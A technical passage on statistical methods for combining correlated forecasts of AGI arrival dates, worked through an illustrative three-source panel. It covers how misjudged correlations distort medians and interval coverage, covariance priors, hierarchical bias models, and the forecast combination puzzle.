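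Each wrong entry in the matrix contributes its error multiplied by the weights of the two sources. If both weights are positive, assuming too little covariance makes the reported spread too narrow, and assuming too much makes it too wide. If one weight is negative, the effects reverse.

These formulas assume the reader has already removed every bias. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) uses a matrix that includes leftover bias as well as covariance. If all three sources in the example panel are still 0.4 log-years too early after the reader's corrections, the expected squared error rises by 0.16 (0.4²), whatever the weights.

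*Coverage* is how often an interval contains the truth. For a reported 90% interval with normal, unbiased errors, it is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(1.645\times\frac{\text{reported standard deviation}}{\text{true standard deviation}}\right)-1$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. AGI arrives only once, so coverage here means the success rate over many imaginary panels with the same error structure.

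### Ignoring correlation

Suppose the example panel's true matrix is the two-block one, where the platform's and insiders' errors have a correlation of 0.8 and the survey's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each. A reader who treats all three as independent weights them equally and reports a median of 7.0 years with a standard deviation of 0.46 log-years. The correct median is 8.6 years, and the true standard deviation of the equal-weight combination is 0.64 log-years. The reader's 90% interval, 3.3 to 15 years, therefore contains the true value only 76% of the time.

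The weights added little error here, since even the best possible weights would give a standard deviation of 0.63. Nearly all the error is in the reported spread, and it grows as the reader adds sources. For $n$ equally accurate sources with the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair, the true variance is $1+(n-1)\rho$ times the reported one. The table gives the coverage of a 90% interval that ignores the correlation.

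| Number of sources | True correlation 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 73% | 69% |
| 10 | 61% | 48% | 43% |
| 30 | 40% | 30% | 26% |

If ten sources have errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.6 but are treated as independent, a 90% interval contains the truth less than half the time. The median is still right, because equal weights are optimal when all the errors are equally correlated. *On the Wisdom of Crowds* (2025) credits this result to Engle and Kelly (2012).

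A correlation of 0.6 isn't extreme. Gaba's *Question the Consensus of Experts* cites earlier research in which managers' sales forecasts had that correlation on average.

A forecast whose spread is too narrow can be costly even when its median is right. Gaba, Popescu and Chen tested ways of combining forecasts on the newsvendor problem, in which a seller has to order stock before knowing demand. Many existing methods were overconfident. A method that allowed for correlation between the forecasts was conservative instead, and in some cases raised expected profit by more than 20%.

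Magnus and Vasnev argue that the same mistake explains why forecasts from the Bank of Japan and the European Central Bank are often misleadingly precise. They conclude that credible ranges require either a correlation estimated from past errors or an assumed one above 0.7. With a correlation of 0.7 for every pair, the example panel's 90% interval runs from 2.2 to 23 years.

In Clemen and Winkler's test on economic forecasts, setting every correlation to zero reduced the mean squared error by an average of 17.4% compared with using the full estimated matrix. But they scored only the central forecasts, not the spreads, so a reader who assumes independence can get a good median and still be badly overconfident.

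A wrong correlation can make even the median less accurate if the sources differ in accuracy. In the earlier example, the platform's error has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the survey's has 1.0. A reader who assumes independence gives the survey 26% of the weight. If the true correlation is 0.8, the combined error has a variance of 0.45, compared with 0.36 for the platform alone, so adding the survey makes the forecast worse.

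*Governed Human–AI Prioritization Under Uncertainty* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026) reports the same reversal in a simulation that combined four estimates of the effort a software task would take. The simulation held each estimator's accuracy fixed and raised the correlation between the estimators' errors. One set of weights depended only on each estimator's past accuracy, and another also took account of how the errors moved together, without allowing negative weights. The table compares each combination's average absolute error with that of the best single estimator.

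| Error correlation | Weights that ignore correlation | Weights that allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.2% better | About the same 42% |
| 0.4 | 15.4% better | 16.6% better |
| 0.6 | 4.4% better | 7.8% better |
| 0.8 | 4.8% worse | 1.7% better |

The data are synthetic, and both researchers work for a company that sells software based on the framework they were studying. Still, the pattern is what the formulas predict. The weights that allowed for correlation came from 2,500 tasks with known outcomes, which AGI forecasting doesn't have.

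### Assuming too much correlation

A cautious reader might deliberately assume a high correlation to get a wider interval. This works when the sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same correlation. For example, if the panel's errors are independent but the reader assumes a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the median does not change. The reported standard deviation is 0.65 instead of the true 0.46, and the 90% interval covers the true value 98% of the time.

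It can fail when one source is more accurate than another. Suppose again that the platform and survey have error standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.0, and that their true correlation is 0.4.

| Assumed correlation | Platform's weight | Median | Reported variance | True variance | Coverage of a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 9.2 years | 0.26 | 0.36 | 84% |
| 0.4 (correct) | 0.86 | 8.1 years | 0.34 | 0.34 | 90% |
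| 0.6 | 1 | 7.0 years | 0.36 | 0.36 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 5.1 years | 0.32 | 0.51 | 81% |
| 0.9 | 1.64 | 3.6 years | 0.24 | 0.88 | 61% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.4 years | 0 | 2.70 | 0% |

A reader who assumes a correlation of 0.8 reports a variance of 0.32, lower than the best achievable 0.34, but the true variance of the resulting estimate is 0.51. Weighting both sources equally (0.46) or using the platform alone (0.36) would have done better. A reader who assumes a perfect correlation would be certain that AGI will arrive in 1.4 years.

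The reported variance peaks at an assumed correlation of 0.6, where the survey's weight reaches zero. *Regression with strongly correlated data* (2007) points out that the peak and the zero weight always coincide, and that nuclear physicists who had puzzled over negative weights hadn't remarked on it. The coincidence follows from the formula for the gap, because a small increase in the assumed covariance changes the reported variance by twice the product of the two weights times that increase. The product turns negative when the survey's weight does, so the variance starts to fall there.

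Particle physicists face this problem when they combine several measurements of the same quantity that share some sources of error. Valassi and Chierici, in *Information and treatment of unknown correlations in the combination of measurements* (2013), argue that a "conservative" correlation should be more likely to overstate the combined error than understate it. The highest possible correlation meets that standard only while all the correlations are fairly low. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) considers two measurements whose errors each have a shared part and a separate part. Assuming that the shared parts are perfectly correlated is the most cautious choice only if the resulting covariance is smaller than the total variance of the more accurate measurement.

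For example, suppose shared causes contribute 0.20 to the platform's error variance of 0.36 and 0.50 to the survey's error variance of 1.0. If the shared parts are perfectly correlated, the covariance is the square root of 0.20 × 0.50, or 0.32, and the overall correlation is 0.53. The assumption is safe here because the covariance is below 0.36. If shared causes contributed 0.30 and 0.80 instead, the covariance would be 0.49, and the same assumption would make the reader overconfident.

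### The wrong blocks, or no common error

A reader can get the size of the correlations right but assign them to the wrong pairs. Suppose someone assigns the 0.8 correlation to the survey and the platform, because both draw on people outside the companies, and assigns 0.3 to each pair that includes the insiders. The insiders' weight rises from 0.27 to 0.46, the survey's falls from 0.46 to 0.27, and the combined median drops from 8.6 years to 5.8.

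The reported standard deviation is 0.63, as before. If the original blocks were right, the true figure is 0.66 and the 90% interval, now 2.0 to 16 years, has 89% coverage, so the mistake has little effect on either measure. But coverage is an average over all the forecasts the panel could have produced, and in most of them the sources would have been closer together than 20, 7 and 2.5 years. For these three forecasts, the original matrix implies only an 83% chance that the regrouped reader's interval contains the truth. Readers could defend either grouping, but the chance of a wait longer than 15 years is 19% with the original blocks and 7% with the new ones.

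Omitting the common error makes the reported spread too small. In the original matrix, all sources share an error with a variance of 0.192. A reader might miss it by estimating each source's error only from how that source differs from the others. Under a flat prior, the weights and the median of 8.6 years stay the same, but the reported standard deviation falls from 0.63 to 0.45 and the 90% interval shrinks from 3.0–24 years to 4.1–18 years. The narrower interval contains the true value only 76% of the time.

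With the earlier prior of 15 years and a standard deviation of 1 log-year, the omission also lowers the median from 10.1 years to 9.5. The forecasts seem more precise than they are, so the prior gets 17% of the weight instead of 29%.

Someone might instead use the correct total error variance of 0.64 for each source and leave out only the error that the two blocks share. The survey then has a correlation of 0 with the other two sources, and the correlation between those two falls to 0.5. The median is 8.2 years, the reported standard deviation is 0.52, and the coverage is 83%.

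### Why high correlations make the weights unstable

For two sources, we can calculate how quickly the first source's weight changes with the assumed correlation:

$$\frac{dw_1}{d\rho}=\frac{\sigma_1\sigma_2\,(\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2)}{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2)^2}$$

The denominator is the square of the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. This variance shrinks as the correlation rises, so the weight becomes more sensitive to the correlation. With standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.0, the weight is nearly five times as sensitive at a correlation of 0.8 as at 0.4. If the two sources are equally accurate, the numerator is zero and the weights stay at one half.

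But equal accuracy is a guess, and mistakes about it matter more when correlation is high. Combining only the platform's and the insiders' forecasts, each with an error standard deviation of 0.8, gives a median of 4.2 years. Nobody could justify or refute raising the insiders' standard deviation to 0.9 from the available evidence. With that change, the platform's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.56 and the median to 4.4 years if the errors are independent, but the weight rises to 0.79 and the median to 5.6 years if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

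No weighting can remove an error that both sources share, so the weights depend only on the errors they don't share. Those errors are small when the correlation is high, so even a modest mistake about either source's total error can be large by comparison.

Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, studied this instability as an explanation for why weighted averages that try to allow for accuracy and dependence tend to perform poorly. They graphed how the weights respond to the inputs and worked out the weights' sampling distribution, which describes how much the estimated weights would vary across different sets of past forecasts. They began with two forecasts and treated larger groups as a sequence of two-forecast combinations. *Unstable Weights in the Combination of Forecasts* (1986) had found, in simulations and in forecasts of US output, that estimated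 weights were often too unstable to beat the best individual forecasts.

Suppose a reader has 20 resolved forecasts from each of two equally accurate sources, so the correct weight for each is 0.5. The estimated weight has a standard deviation of about 0.12 if the sources' errors are independent, but 0.51 if the errors have a correlation of 0.9. With that correlation, one of the sources gets a negative weight about a third of the time.

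Such erratic weights do surprisingly little harm on average. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives the variance that uncertain weights add to a combined forecast:

$$\text{var}(\hat w)\times\text{var}(y_1-y_2)$$

Here $\hat w$ is the estimated weight, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two forecasts. High correlation makes the first factor large and the second small. In the example of 20 resolved forecasts, uncertain weights add about 6% to the variance whether the correlation is 0 or 0.9. This is because highly correlated sources normally give similar answers, so it doesn't matter much how the reader weights them.

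AGI forecasts lack this protection because they are far apart. With the platform at 7 years and the insiders at 2.5, an error of 0.5 in the weight can move the median from 4.2 years to one source's own date. A reader who sets the weights by judgement, without any resolved forecasts, faces the same problem.

### Checking the matrix against the forecasts

The forecasts themselves offer a rough check on the matrix, because highly correlated sources should nearly agree. The percentages given earlier for the panel's disagreement come from this quantity:

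$$Q=(x-\hat\theta\mathbf 1)'A^{-1}(x-\hat\theta\mathbf 1)$$

$Q$ measures how far the forecasts are from the combined estimate, relative to the disagreement the matrix predicts. If the matrix is right, $Q$ follows a chi-square distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are sources. With three sources, its average is 2 and the chance of a value at least as large as the observed $Q$ is $e^{-Q/2}$.

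For the example panel, $Q$ is 7.1 with the original blocks and 3.4 with independent errors. The gap between the platform and the insiders contributes 4.1 of the 7.1, and the survey's distance from their midpoint contributes the rest.

The panel's disagreement is only weak evidence that the correlations are too high. It is about 2.7 times as likely under independence as under the original blocks, so a reader who initially thought the blocks four times as plausible as independence should still prefer them, by 1.5 to 1. The misfit also has other possible explanations.

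| Assumption | $Q$ | Chance of a $Q$ this large | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original blocks | 7.1 | 3% | 8.6 years | 3.0 to 24 years |
| Survey and platform in one block | 7.2 | 3% | 5.8 years | 2.0 to 16 years |
| Independent errors | 3.4 | 18% | 7.0 years | 3.3 to 15 years |
| Original blocks, with every standard deviation raised to 1.2 | 3.1 | 21% | 8.6 years | 1.8 to 41 years |
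| Original blocks, with the insiders' forecast corrected to 5 years | 2.2 | 33% | 10.4 years | 3.7 to 29 years |

The last row covers the case where the insiders had an easier milestone in mind, one that will arrive in half the time, and the reader missed this when adjusting for definitions. Real company leaders often leave their definition of AGI vague, so a mistake of that size is quite possible. It would explain most of the misfit without any change to the correlations.

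Variances that are too small are just as plausible an explanation for the panel's disagreement as correlations that are too high, and larger errors fit the disagreement slightly better than independence does. Lowering the correlations would narrow the interval, but raising the variances would make it much wider. A reader who responds to disagreement by lowering the correlations could therefore become more confident when they should have become less so. I would check the panel's definitions of AGI before changing either the correlations or the variances.

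The check also can't help choose between the two ways of drawing the blocks, which give almost the same $Q$ but medians nearly three years apart. And it can't detect a common error of any size, because moving every forecast equally leaves the gaps between them, and so $Q$, unchanged. A cluster of AGI forecasts could therefore pass the check easily and still be wrong by decades.

### The mistakes compared

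The table uses the examples above, with a flat prior and standard deviations in log-years. Readers can respond to these risks by treating the correlations as uncertain or by using simpler weights.

| Mistake | Effect on the median | Effect on the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring correlation in the example panel | 7.0 years instead of 8.6 | Too narrow: 0.46 reported, 0.64 true; 76% coverage |
| Ignoring a correlation of 0.6 among ten equally accurate sources | None | Far too narrow: 0.25 reported, 0.64 true; 48% coverage |
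| Assuming 0.5 for three equally accurate, independent sources | None | Too wide: 0.65 reported, 0.46 true; 98% coverage |
| Assuming 0.8 instead of 0.4 for two sources of unequal accuracy | 5.1 years instead of 8.1 | Too narrow: 0.57 reported, 0.71 true; 81% coverage |
| Putting the survey and platform in one block | 5.8 years instead of 8.6 | Almost right: 0.63 reported, 0.66 true; 89% coverage |
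| Omitting the common error | None | Too narrow: 0.45 reported, 0.63 true; 76% coverage |

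## Uncertain correlations, and the case for a simple average

Most of the mistakes compared above came from choosing one covariance matrix and treating it as certain. Bayes' theorem also works when the matrix is uncertain. A supra-Bayesian can put a prior on both the matrix and the arrival date, then update both using the forecasts. Many practitioners would skip the matrix and take a simple average. In fields with long track records, a simple average often works better than one with weights estimated from past errors.

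### A prior on the covariance matrix

As Fernandes notes, Winkler and later Clemen and Winkler extended the normal model to an unknown $\Sigma$. They used an *inverse-Wishart* prior, a probability distribution over covariance matrices. The reader chooses a central matrix $A$ and the degrees of freedom $\nu$, which set how tightly the prior clusters around $A$. Clemen and Winkler treat $\nu$ as an equivalent sample size, so with $\nu=10$ the reader is about as sure of $A$ as someone who had seen ten past sets of errors.

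Averaging the normal likelihood over every matrix in the prior gives:

$$L(x\mid\theta)\;\propto\;\left[1+\frac{(x-\theta\mathbf 1)'A^{-1}(x-\theta\mathbf 1)}{\nu}\right]^{-(\nu+1)/2}$$

The product in the numerator equals $Q+(\theta-\hat\theta)^2/V$, where $\hat\theta$, $V$ and $Q$ are the combined estimate, its variance and the measure of disagreement from earlier, all calculated with $A$. With a flat prior on the arrival date, the posterior is therefore a t-distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. Its centre is $\hat\theta$ and its squared scale is:

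$$V\left(1+\frac{Q}{\nu}\right)$$

*A Bayes Approach for Combining Correlated Estimates* (Geisser, 1965) derives a more general result that reduces to this one when each source gives a single forecast. The term $Q/\nu$, which the normal model lacked, makes the posterior wider when the sources disagree.

The table applies the formula to the example panel, with the original two-block matrix as $A$. The last column shows the result if all three sources had forecast 8.6 years.

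| Confidence in the matrix | 90% interval for the panel | 90% interval if the sources agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ($\nu=4$) | 0.9 to 81 years | 2.2 to 33 years |
| Moderate ($\nu=10$) | 1.9 to 38 years | 2.7 to 27 years |
| Strong ($\nu=50$) | 2.8 to 27 years | 3.0 to 25 years |
| Certain | 3.0 to 24 years | 3.0 to 24 years |

The median is 8.6 years in every row. Lindley's t-distributions, described earlier, could split the posterior into two peaks because each source had its own chance of a very large error. Here the reader is unsure about the whole matrix, so disagreement between the sources suggests that errors in general are larger than the reader thought, and the posterior widens around the same centre.

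The inverse-Wishart uses one number, $\nu$, to set the reader's doubt about both the variances and the correlations, so it can't express confidence in the variances together with doubt about the correlations. A low $\nu$ also implies larger errors on average. With three sources and $\nu=10$, the average variance in the prior is 1.07, compared with 0.64 in $A$, and with $\nu=4$ the average is infinite. These larger variances account for some of the extra width in the first row.

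Clemen and Winkler's printed rule for updating the covariance matrix with past errors averages the inverses of the prior and sample matrices. Geisser's derivation instead adds the matrices themselves, as Bayes' theorem requires. For a single source with a prior variance of 0.64 and an equally weighted sample variance of 0.16, the printed rule gives 0.26 and Geisser's gives 0.40. The two rules agree for AGI because there are no past errors to add.

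In economics, a reader can start with a rough $A$ and correct it using forty quarters of forecast errors. A reader of AGI forecasts can learn only from the disagreement within a single panel, so $A$ and $\nu$ stay almost as the reader first set them. Even that disagreement provides no information about $\Sigma$ if each source might have its own unknown bias. Geisser points out that one observation from a population whose means are all unknown carries no information about the covariance matrix, and that collecting such single observations from many populations doesn't help. Asking the same sources about fusion power and a Mars landing would therefore not reveal $\Sigma$ if their unknown biases differed from one question to the next.

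Claiming total ignorance doesn't work either. Geisser's prior for ignorance, which corresponds to $\nu=0$, gives a posterior only when there are more sets of observations than sources. For the panel, a proper prior needs $\nu$ above 2. So a reader has to claim some knowledge of the matrix to get a posterior, and the choice between $\nu=4$ and $\nu=10$ moves the late end of the interval by more than forty years.

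### Averaging over a few matrices

It may be easier to name several specific matrices and say how plausible each one is. The reader calculates a posterior for each matrix and averages the posteriors, giving more weight to matrices that made the observed forecasts more likely. With a flat prior on the date, the likelihood of matrix $A$ is proportional to:

$$|A|^{-1/2}\;V^{1/2}\;e^{-Q/2}$$

The first two factors are smaller for a matrix that allows a wide range of disagreements, and the last is smaller for a matrix that fits this particular disagreement badly. In the table, four of the matrices used so far have equal prior probability.

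| Matrix | Prior | After seeing the forecasts | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original blocks | 25% | 14% | 8.6 years | 3.0 to 24 years |
| Survey and platform in one block | 25% | 13% | 5.8 years | 2.0 to 16 years |
| Midpoints of the judged ranges | 25% | 29% | 7.3 years | 2.5 to 21 years |
| Original blocks, standard deviations of 1.2 | 25% | 44% | 8.6 years | 1.8 to 41 years |
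| **Average of the four posteriors** | | | **7.7 years** | **2.2 to 30 years** |

The matrix with larger errors gains the most probability because the panel's forecasts are far apart. If all three sources had forecast 8.6 years, its probability would have fallen to 14% and the averaged interval would have run from 2.8 to 26 years. Disagreement widens the interval here too, but the reader can see which assumption causes this.

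The answer depends on which candidate matrices are included. If independent errors were added as a fifth candidate with the same prior probability as the others, independence would get a posterior probability of 27%, because it also predicts wide disagreement, even though the track records already count against it. A reader should set the prior probabilities before checking how well each matrix fits. Save advises trying several dependence structures, and this approach also combines their results into a single arrival distribution.

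### Hierarchical models of bias

The third option models where the shared errors come from. In a *hierarchical model*, the sources' biases are themselves draws from a distribution:

$$x_i=\theta+b_i+e_i,\qquad b_i\sim N(\beta,\omega^2),\qquad \beta\sim N(0,\gamma^2)$$

Here $\beta$ is the average bias of AGI forecasters in general, and $\omega$ measures how much the biases of individual sources differ from it. Since nobody knows $\beta$, it acts as a common error with variance $\gamma^2$. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.44 log-years reproduces the common error in the example panel. In 1998, Lipscomb, Parmigiani and Hasselblad applied a hierarchical model to expert judgements about physician staffing.

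The structure is useful when a source has a short record. Suppose the platform's 7 years had not yet been corrected for bias, and its forecasts on four resolved questions about AI progress had been too late by 0.5 log-years on average. If single-question errors have a standard deviation of 0.8, that average has a variance of 0.16. Suppose also that comparable sources have an average bias of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and so the same variance. The two averages then get equal weight, so the best estimate of the platform's bias is 0.35, and the corrected forecast is 4.9 years. Using the platform's record alone would have given 4.2 years. Both corrections assume that errors on short-run questions carry over to AGI dates, which is doubtful for reasons given earlier.

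*Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) presents a related model for yes-or-no questions, with a skill parameter for each forecaster and a difficulty parameter for each question. The difficulty parameter accounts for correlation, because many people miss a hard question at once. On 180 questions answered by 85 people, the model's combined probabilities had a better Brier score (the average squared gap between probability and outcome) than those of related Bayesian models, including overconfident ones that assumed independence. The arrival of AGI would be one more question in such a model, and other questions could inform its difficulty parameter only if the reader believed they were similar to it.

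### The forecast combination puzzle

All three methods take a lot of effort to express judgements that the reader can't check. The strongest objection to them is that simple combinations that ignore correlations, such as a plain average, often do better than methods that try to estimate the best weights (Timmermann 2006, *Forecast Combinations*). Economists call this the *forecast combination puzzle*, because a method that uses more information should do better.

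In Clemen and Winkler's test on four economic models, a simple average had a mean squared error 17.6% lower than the estimated weights did, averaged over eight sets of forecasts. Even giving all the weight to whichever model had the *largest* error last time beat the estimated weights, with a mean squared error 10.6% lower.

Estimation error explains most of this. Suppose a reader estimates $\Sigma$ from $T$ past sets of errors for $n$ unbiased sources, and the errors are normal and independent from one occasion to the next. The expected squared error of the resulting combination, compared with that of the truly optimal weights, is:

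$$\frac{T-1}{T-n}$$

With four models and 20 past forecasts, the ratio is 19/16, or 1.19. If equal weights had been optimal, switching to them would have cut the squared error by 16%, close to the 17.6% that Clemen and Winkler observed. With only five past forecasts, the ratio is 4, which is how their extreme cases arose.

Equal weights raise the example panel's error variance by only 3.4% if the original blocks are right. Estimated weights would do better only with at least 62 sets of past errors, and each set would require AGI to have arrived.

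Modelling the dependence between forecasts can improve a combined forecast when there are many outcomes to learn from. In a 1999 review, Clemen and Winkler found that simple rules generally performed well, but a method that modelled dependence did best in a study of precipitation forecasts. That study, *Unanimity and Compromise Among Probability Forecasters*, fitted several Bayesian models to a large set of meteorological data. Weather services learn every day whether it rained, so they can estimate dependence far more precisely than economists can.

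The puzzle is about weights learned from past errors, and AGI forecasters have no past errors to learn from. Weights based on judged correlations avoid sampling error, but there is no reason to think the judgements are more accurate than estimates from twenty observations, so the objection still applies to these weights.

### Staying close to equal weights

A prior on $\Sigma$ can lead to a simple average, which a supra-Bayesian should use if they regard the sources as interchangeable. Clemen and Winkler used an inverse-Wishart prior in which every model had the same variance and every pair had a correlation of 0.7. As they strengthened the prior, the weights moved toward equality. With 20 past forecasts, a prior equivalent to four more lowered the mean squared error by an average of 13% compared with using the past errors alone, and a prior equivalent to 20 more lowered it by 17%.

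Clemen and Winkler thought this was reasonable for forecasters in the same "league". AGI forecasters disagree about whether a survey of researchers is in the same league as people who have used unreleased systems. Clemen and Winkler also suggested treating forecasters as interchangeable only within a type, such as econometric models or human judges. The blocks in the example panel follow that idea.

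A related compromise keeps a separate variance for each source but uses one correlation for every pair. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* reports that this method outperformed alternatives on macroeconomic and experimental forecasts with short histories. It attributes the success of simple methods partly to the same estimation error. For the example panel, the compromise is the equal-correlation case worked out earlier, which gives a median of 7.0 years.

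Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, use the current forecasts as well as past performance. In one version of their method, the weights add up to one, can't be negative, and minimize:

$$\sum_i w_i^2(x_i-\bar x)^2+\lambda\sum_i(w_i-s_i)^2$$

The first term penalizes weight on forecasts far from the average, $\bar x$. The second, a *regularization* term, pulls the weights toward prior weights $s_i$ based on track records or judgement. In this version, the second term can be interpreted as a Bayesian prior on the weights. The method beat the benchmarks in tests on Walmart sales and on forecasts of the US economy, including those from a panel whose membership changed over time.

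For the example panel, with equal prior weights and $\lambda=1$, it gives the platform 51% of the weight and the other two about 24% each. The median stays at 7.0 years because the survey and the insiders are about equally far from the platform on the log scale. But the platform gets the extra weight only because its forecast lies between the other two. Su and colleagues acknowledge that a forecaster far from the crowd may have valuable private information, which is a serious possibility with company insiders.

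*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) keeps the weights unchanged and corrects the combined forecast afterwards. It revisits the example that started this literature, two models' forecasts of monthly passenger miles flown in 1953. The models had mean squared errors of 196 and 188, and their average had 150. The average tended to miss in the same direction for months at a time, so adding half of its previous error to the next forecast lowered the mean squared error to 103. On US economic surveys, the same kind of correction made poor estimated-weight forecasts competitive again, but the benefit largely disappeared for forecasts four quarters ahead. An AGI forecaster has no previous arrival from which to calculate an error, and would be forecasting years ahead.

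### What a simple average leaves open

The objection therefore largely succeeds for the weights. In practice, though, the result of equal weighting depends on how many sources of each kind happen to be on the list. If four more insiders also forecast 2.5 years, the simple average falls from 7.0 to 3.9 years. The estimate of a supra-Bayesian who gives all the insiders and the platform a correlation of 0.8 with one another falls only from 8.6 to 6.8 years. Averaging within each type of source first, and then across types, keeps the simple average at 7.0 years.

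The objection is much weaker for the spread. An average of three medians is a single date, and to put a range around it, the reader must judge how large the errors are and how much of them is shared. With equal weights and error standard deviations of 0.8, the 90% interval is 3.3 to 15 years if the errors are independent and 2.1 to 24 years if every pair has a correlation of 0.8. Anyone who reports the first interval is assuming zero correlation, even if they declined to choose a value. *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the same set of opinions can arise from many different states of evidence, and that combining opinions alone ignores the difference.

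A defender of simple methods can reply that averaging the sources' whole distributions does provide a spread. An equal-weight linear pool of the panel has a variance, in log-years, of

$$0.64+0.72=1.36$$

where 0.64 is the average variance of the three distributions and 0.72 is the variance of their medians. The standard deviation is 1.17, nearly twice the 0.63 from the normal model with the original blocks.

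| Method | 90% interval for the panel | 90% interval if all three said 8.6 years |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight linear pool | 1.1 to 47 years | 2.3 to 32 years |
| Normal model, original blocks | 3.0 to 24 years | 3.0 to 24 years |
| Average over four matrices | 2.2 to 30 years | 2.8 to 26 years |
| Inverse-Wishart prior, $\nu=10$ | 1.9 to 38 years | 2.7 to 27 years |

The linear pool is appropriate when one source has the right distribution but the reader can't tell which. If three such sources disagree, the reader should be more uncertain than any of them. The normal model instead treats each forecast as a noisy measurement of the same date, so even conflicting forecasts can narrow the range. For these forecasts, if the original blocks are right, the pool's 90% interval has a more than 99% chance of containing the true date, so it is much too wide.

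But the extra width protects against stated errors that are too small. In earlier tests on expert panels, equal-weight averages of distributions were better calibrated than copula combinations, largely because the experts had been overconfident. An inverse-Wishart prior with $\nu$ of about 7 gives the panel nearly the same late limit as the pool, 47 years. A reader who trusts the correlation matrix no more than this prior implies would lose little by using the pool for this panel.

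The two methods give different results when the sources agree. The linear pool then has a standard deviation of 0.8 log-years, which a supra-Bayesian would report only if all the errors were perfectly correlated. A reader who believes that AGI sources share much but not all of their error should have a narrower distribution than the pool in that case, and needs an estimate of the shared error to work out how much narrower.
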